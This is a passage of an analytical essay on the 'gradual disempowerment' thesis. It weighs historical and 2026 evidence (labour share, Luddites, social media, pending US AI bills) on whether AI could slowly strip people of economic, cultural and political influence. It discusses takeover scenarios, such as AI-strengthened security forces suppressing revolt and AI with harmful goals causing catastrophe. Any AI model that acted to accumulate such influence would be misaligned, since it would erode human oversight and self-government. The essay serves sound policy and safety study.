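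Votes can spread ownership. Alaskans voted two to one for a constitutional amendment that puts part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund. In 2014 the fund paid every eligible resident $1,884. But in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend because the state was short of money, and Alaska's supreme court upheld the veto. A dividend from AI would depend on politics in the same way.

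The horse comparison is therefore good evidence about how quickly a worker can lose economic value once a substitute is general enough, but poor evidence about losing influence, because horses never had any.

### Workers' share of income

Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026 (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A different measure, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). The Bureau's figure is higher because it covers a narrower part of the economy and counts some of the income of self-employed people as pay.

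Generative AI can't explain most of this decline, because much of it came before ChatGPT existed. Economists have also blamed competition from imports, weaker unions and the growth of very profitable large firms. Workers' total pay can also rise while their share of national income falls. If national income grows by 4% and workers' share slips from 50.5% to 49.6%, their total pay rises by 2.1%.

Workers' share has also fallen and recovered before, though the fall during the Industrial Revolution lasted two generations. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%.

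The recovery happened while new factories, railways and offices needed more people. If AI could fill the new jobs as well as the old ones, employers would have no such reason to raise wages. The current figures fit the disempowerment argument and several less dramatic explanations equally well. A steep fall in wages and employment in the occupations where AI was most capable, with no growth in other jobs, would be much stronger evidence for the argument.

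### How hard competition pushes

American farming also gives some evidence on the third premise, that competition punishes those who hold back. Competition did punish farmers who kept using animals, but it took decades. Csorba cites a 1943 study of Southern farms, in which using a tractor instead of mules saved up to half the operating cost per acre on certain jobs. Yet 17% of American farms still had horses or mules and no tractor in 1954. Most were small, and owners were steadily merging farms like these into larger ones.

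Some people can hold out much longer. The Amish, a Christian group that restricts its use of modern technology, still farm with horses and number more than 400,000 in North America. They survive partly because the law protects their land and they are content with a simpler life, but they have little influence on the society around them.

A law can also take away the advantage of going first. Suppose a supermarket chain sells $100 million of goods a year at a cost of $98 million, and human checks on its AI would add $3 million a year. If it were the only chain to pay for the checks, it would lose $1 million a year. If the law required all chains to have them, each could raise its prices by about 3% without losing customers to a cheaper rival.

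Sharma and colleagues expect the first strong competition to come from people working with AI, before AI competes on its own. Such teams could win business because they are faster, even if their work increasingly expressed values that the people in them didn't really hold. A law requiring a person in every job might not prevent this.

No government can set rules for all its rivals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay critical of the thesis, expects the leading countries and companies to coordinate anyway, because there are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and they could ask truthful AI advisers what would happen if they kept racing. The agreement to phase out CFCs gives this view some support. But slowing down military AI might weaken a country's armed forces, a risk that phasing out CFCs didn't carry.

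### Does culture come first?

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because people use the values they get from culture to govern the economy and the state. If AI distorts those values, voters choose worse politicians, who regulate AI badly, and AI then spreads further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper says that social media algorithms have radicalised politics and shifted elections.

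The evidence on social media is less clear. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues switched thousands of Facebook and Instagram users from an algorithmic feed to one that showed the newest posts first. The users spent less time on the sites, but after three months their political attitudes had hardly changed. Three months is short, and the experiment couldn't undo years of influence on politicians and newspapers. But it does show that we can't take the algorithm's effect on political attitudes for granted.

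*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts part of the cultural argument. In the past, a group whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children tended to die out, which limited how harmful a culture could become. That limit would be weaker if AI did the work. But the essay predicts that people will remain the main customers for culture and will copy those who are visibly doing well. It seems plausible that this would limit harm people can see, such as a friend no longer leaving the house, but less likely that it would prevent a slow change in what everybody thinks is normal.

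### The missing resistance

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes matters worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. But historically, people have interpreted new technologies, organised for or against them, and changed their course.

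Jedlička's main precedents are English. In 1811 and 1812, Luddite textile workers smashed machinery that threatened their trades. From 1830, farm labourers in the Swing Riots destroyed threshing machines, which had taken much of their winter work. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived.

The Luddites lost. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent in thousands of soldiers, and the machines spread. The Swing rioters achieved more, although the courts hanged 19 of them. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck later found that places near the riots were more likely to elect supporters of parliamentary reform in 1831. Parliament gave more men the vote the following year. Resistance to a machine can therefore change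 who has power even if it doesn't stop the machine.

Jedlička expects AI to create two political camps. People whose living depends on AI, such as employees of AI companies and their suppliers, would defend its expansion, which would be the second link of indirect reproduction in political form. People who had lost jobs or independence to AI would form the other camp. Many of them would be skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than Georgian farm labourers did. Hollywood's screenwriters, for example, went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won, among other things, limits on how studios may use AI.

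He also thinks a worldwide, permanent loss of control is less likely because countries differ. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, China's government keeps close control of its companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary measures. A failure in one need not spread to the others. But the countries that regulate most carefully could fall behind the others.

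Kulveit and colleagues mention revolt, but according to Jedlička they assume that security forces strengthened by AI would prevent it. This may be their most important disagreement. Past governments had to rely on soldiers and police, who sometimes refused to fire on a crowd, whereas an automated force might not refuse.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth slide into disempowerment seem less likely, but he doesn't claim that resistance will succeed. He writes that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that societies that escaped earlier traps may have just been lucky. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest broke out.

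### Resistance in 2026

American politics in 2026 gives Jedlička some support. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories depended on AI for their living, so they don't fit neatly into either of his camps.

Congress moved slowly. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In the Senate, no vote was scheduled on John Kennedy's planned AI "kill switch" bill, the superintelligence ban Bernie Sanders wanted, or Josh Hawley's safety bill, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional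 leaders for a vote on their bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

The proposals grew stronger over the autumn. In July, the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act wanted uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By December, there were three serious frontier AI bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

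All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None is law yet, but the White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

This response would be hard to explain if disempowerment were purely self-reinforcing. But the bills mostly concern dangerous models, and gradual disempowerment can happen without one. The three bills' shared design would still let a company replace its whole staff with an approved model, or a government department hand over its planning to one. The events of 2026 show that people will resist a danger they can picture, but are weaker evidence that they will resist a series of useful products.

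### Passing the burden along

Kulveit objects that some critics count on one institution to make up for the failure of another, which he compares to a shell game in which the pea is always under a different shell. When told that automation could destroy people's economic power, these critics answer that the state will redistribute income. They then answer the worry that a state may stop caring about people whose work and taxes it no longer needs by saying that culture and democracy will keep it in line.

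This reply works well against anyone who relies on ownership alone. Shares are worth something only if courts enforce the owners' rights, and courts depend on a government that obeys their rulings.

But this doesn't prove that all the protections will fail. Suppose the economy, the state and culture each have a 30% chance of failing people. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three is only 2.7%. If a single cause, such as the loss of people's usefulness, causes all three, the chance could be close to 30%. Critics mostly assume the failures are fairly independent, while Kulveit and colleagues think they are closely linked. Nobody has measured how closely linked they are.

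*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects instead that the argument doesn't show how everybody would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages and own nothing, all income goes to people who own capital. If AI systems did earn wages, people could tax them heavily. Its author therefore expects power to end up with a few owners, executives and officials, and guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with harmful goals, is about ten times as likely as well-behaved AI disempowering all humans.

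For most people the difference might not matter much. Someone who has no job, few assets and a vote that changes nothing has lost influence whether an executive or an AI system now has it. The objection does matter for policy, because if it is right, laws against the concentration of wealth and power are more urgent than limits on AI's role in decisions. Another question in the essay is whether leaving decisions to AI would be bad at all if the AI were wiser than people and truly on their side. Kulveit and colleagues worry more about people handing over control without meaning to.

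The same essay argues that people can deal with gradual problems as they appear. They often can, and this is the best reason to expect a better outcome than the five premises suggest. But horse numbers fell fastest at the end of their decline, and at a similar stage of human disempowerment, the people with the most reason to object may have the least leverage.

### What Kulveit and colleagues would do

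Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of remedy:

- **Measurement:** researchers would track how much influence people and AI have over the economy, culture and politics, and agree on warning signs.
- **Limits on AI's influence:** governments would require human oversight and tax revenue from AI progressively, and cultural norms would support human decisions.
- **Stronger human control:** countries would improve their democratic procedures, developers would keep AI understandable, and people would have AI delegates to represent them.
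- **Alignment of whole systems:** researchers would study how to keep economies and governments serving people, in addition to making each AI system behave well.

Measurement seems the most useful step now, because it is inexpensive and the early stages of disempowerment would feel like success. Oversight rules only work if people still know the work well enough to catch mistakes, so the rules would have to come with training and practice.

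Taxes on AI could backfire. A government that depended on them for revenue would have the same reasons as an oil state to neglect its citizens, and it would want more AI to tax, just as Loudoun County wants more servers. *Position* proposes passing a tax early, while governments still have reasons to care about citizens. Alaska's experience suggests paying part of the money directly to residents, so that they have something to defend, and giving those payments stronger legal protection than Alaska's have.

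An AI delegate might help a person follow legislation or negotiate with a company that has its own AI. It would also give that person one more reason to depend on AI. A delegate that people could easily replace, from a supplier with no stake in the decision, would be safer than one built into a platform they couldn't leave.

### An old trend or a break with the past?

Even people who take the argument seriously disagree about how new the danger is. Some see AI as the latest stage of an old trend. Money bought political influence long before AI, and in a democracy today, a majority of citizens might fail to make a company turn off a particular data centre, because the company has legal rights and may have powerful allies. Others, including Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, stress that the situation changes once people are no longer needed.

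If AI continues an old trend, the past is a fairly good guide to how fast it will spread, whether societies can reverse that spread and how they will respond. Organisations usually take decades to rebuild themselves around a new technology, which supports the slow timetable in *AI as Normal Technology*. Governments have removed harmful products when a substitute was ready. British workers eventually got a larger share of the gains from industry, though it took a long time. On this evidence, people would probably suffer serious losses and then recover some of them.

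No technology has yet replaced people in nearly every role, so we can't learn from history what happens when one does. DeLong explains why earlier machines didn't. Engines replaced muscles and looms replaced fingers, but every machine still needed a human brain to guide it, so human brains became more valuable. AI is the first technology that could replace the brain as well.

This also limits what past recoveries can prove, because people often won them by refusing to work. In August 1980, strikers at the Gdańsk shipyard forced Poland's communist government to accept an independent trade union, Solidarity. The government banned it two years later, but new strikes in 1988 helped to bring about talks, and Solidarity won almost every seat it could contest in the 1989 elections. If AI had run the shipyards, the government could have ignored the strikes. Poles might still have protested in the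 streets, and soldiers might still have refused to shoot them. Pensioners have kept their influence without working, but most other voters in their countries still work.
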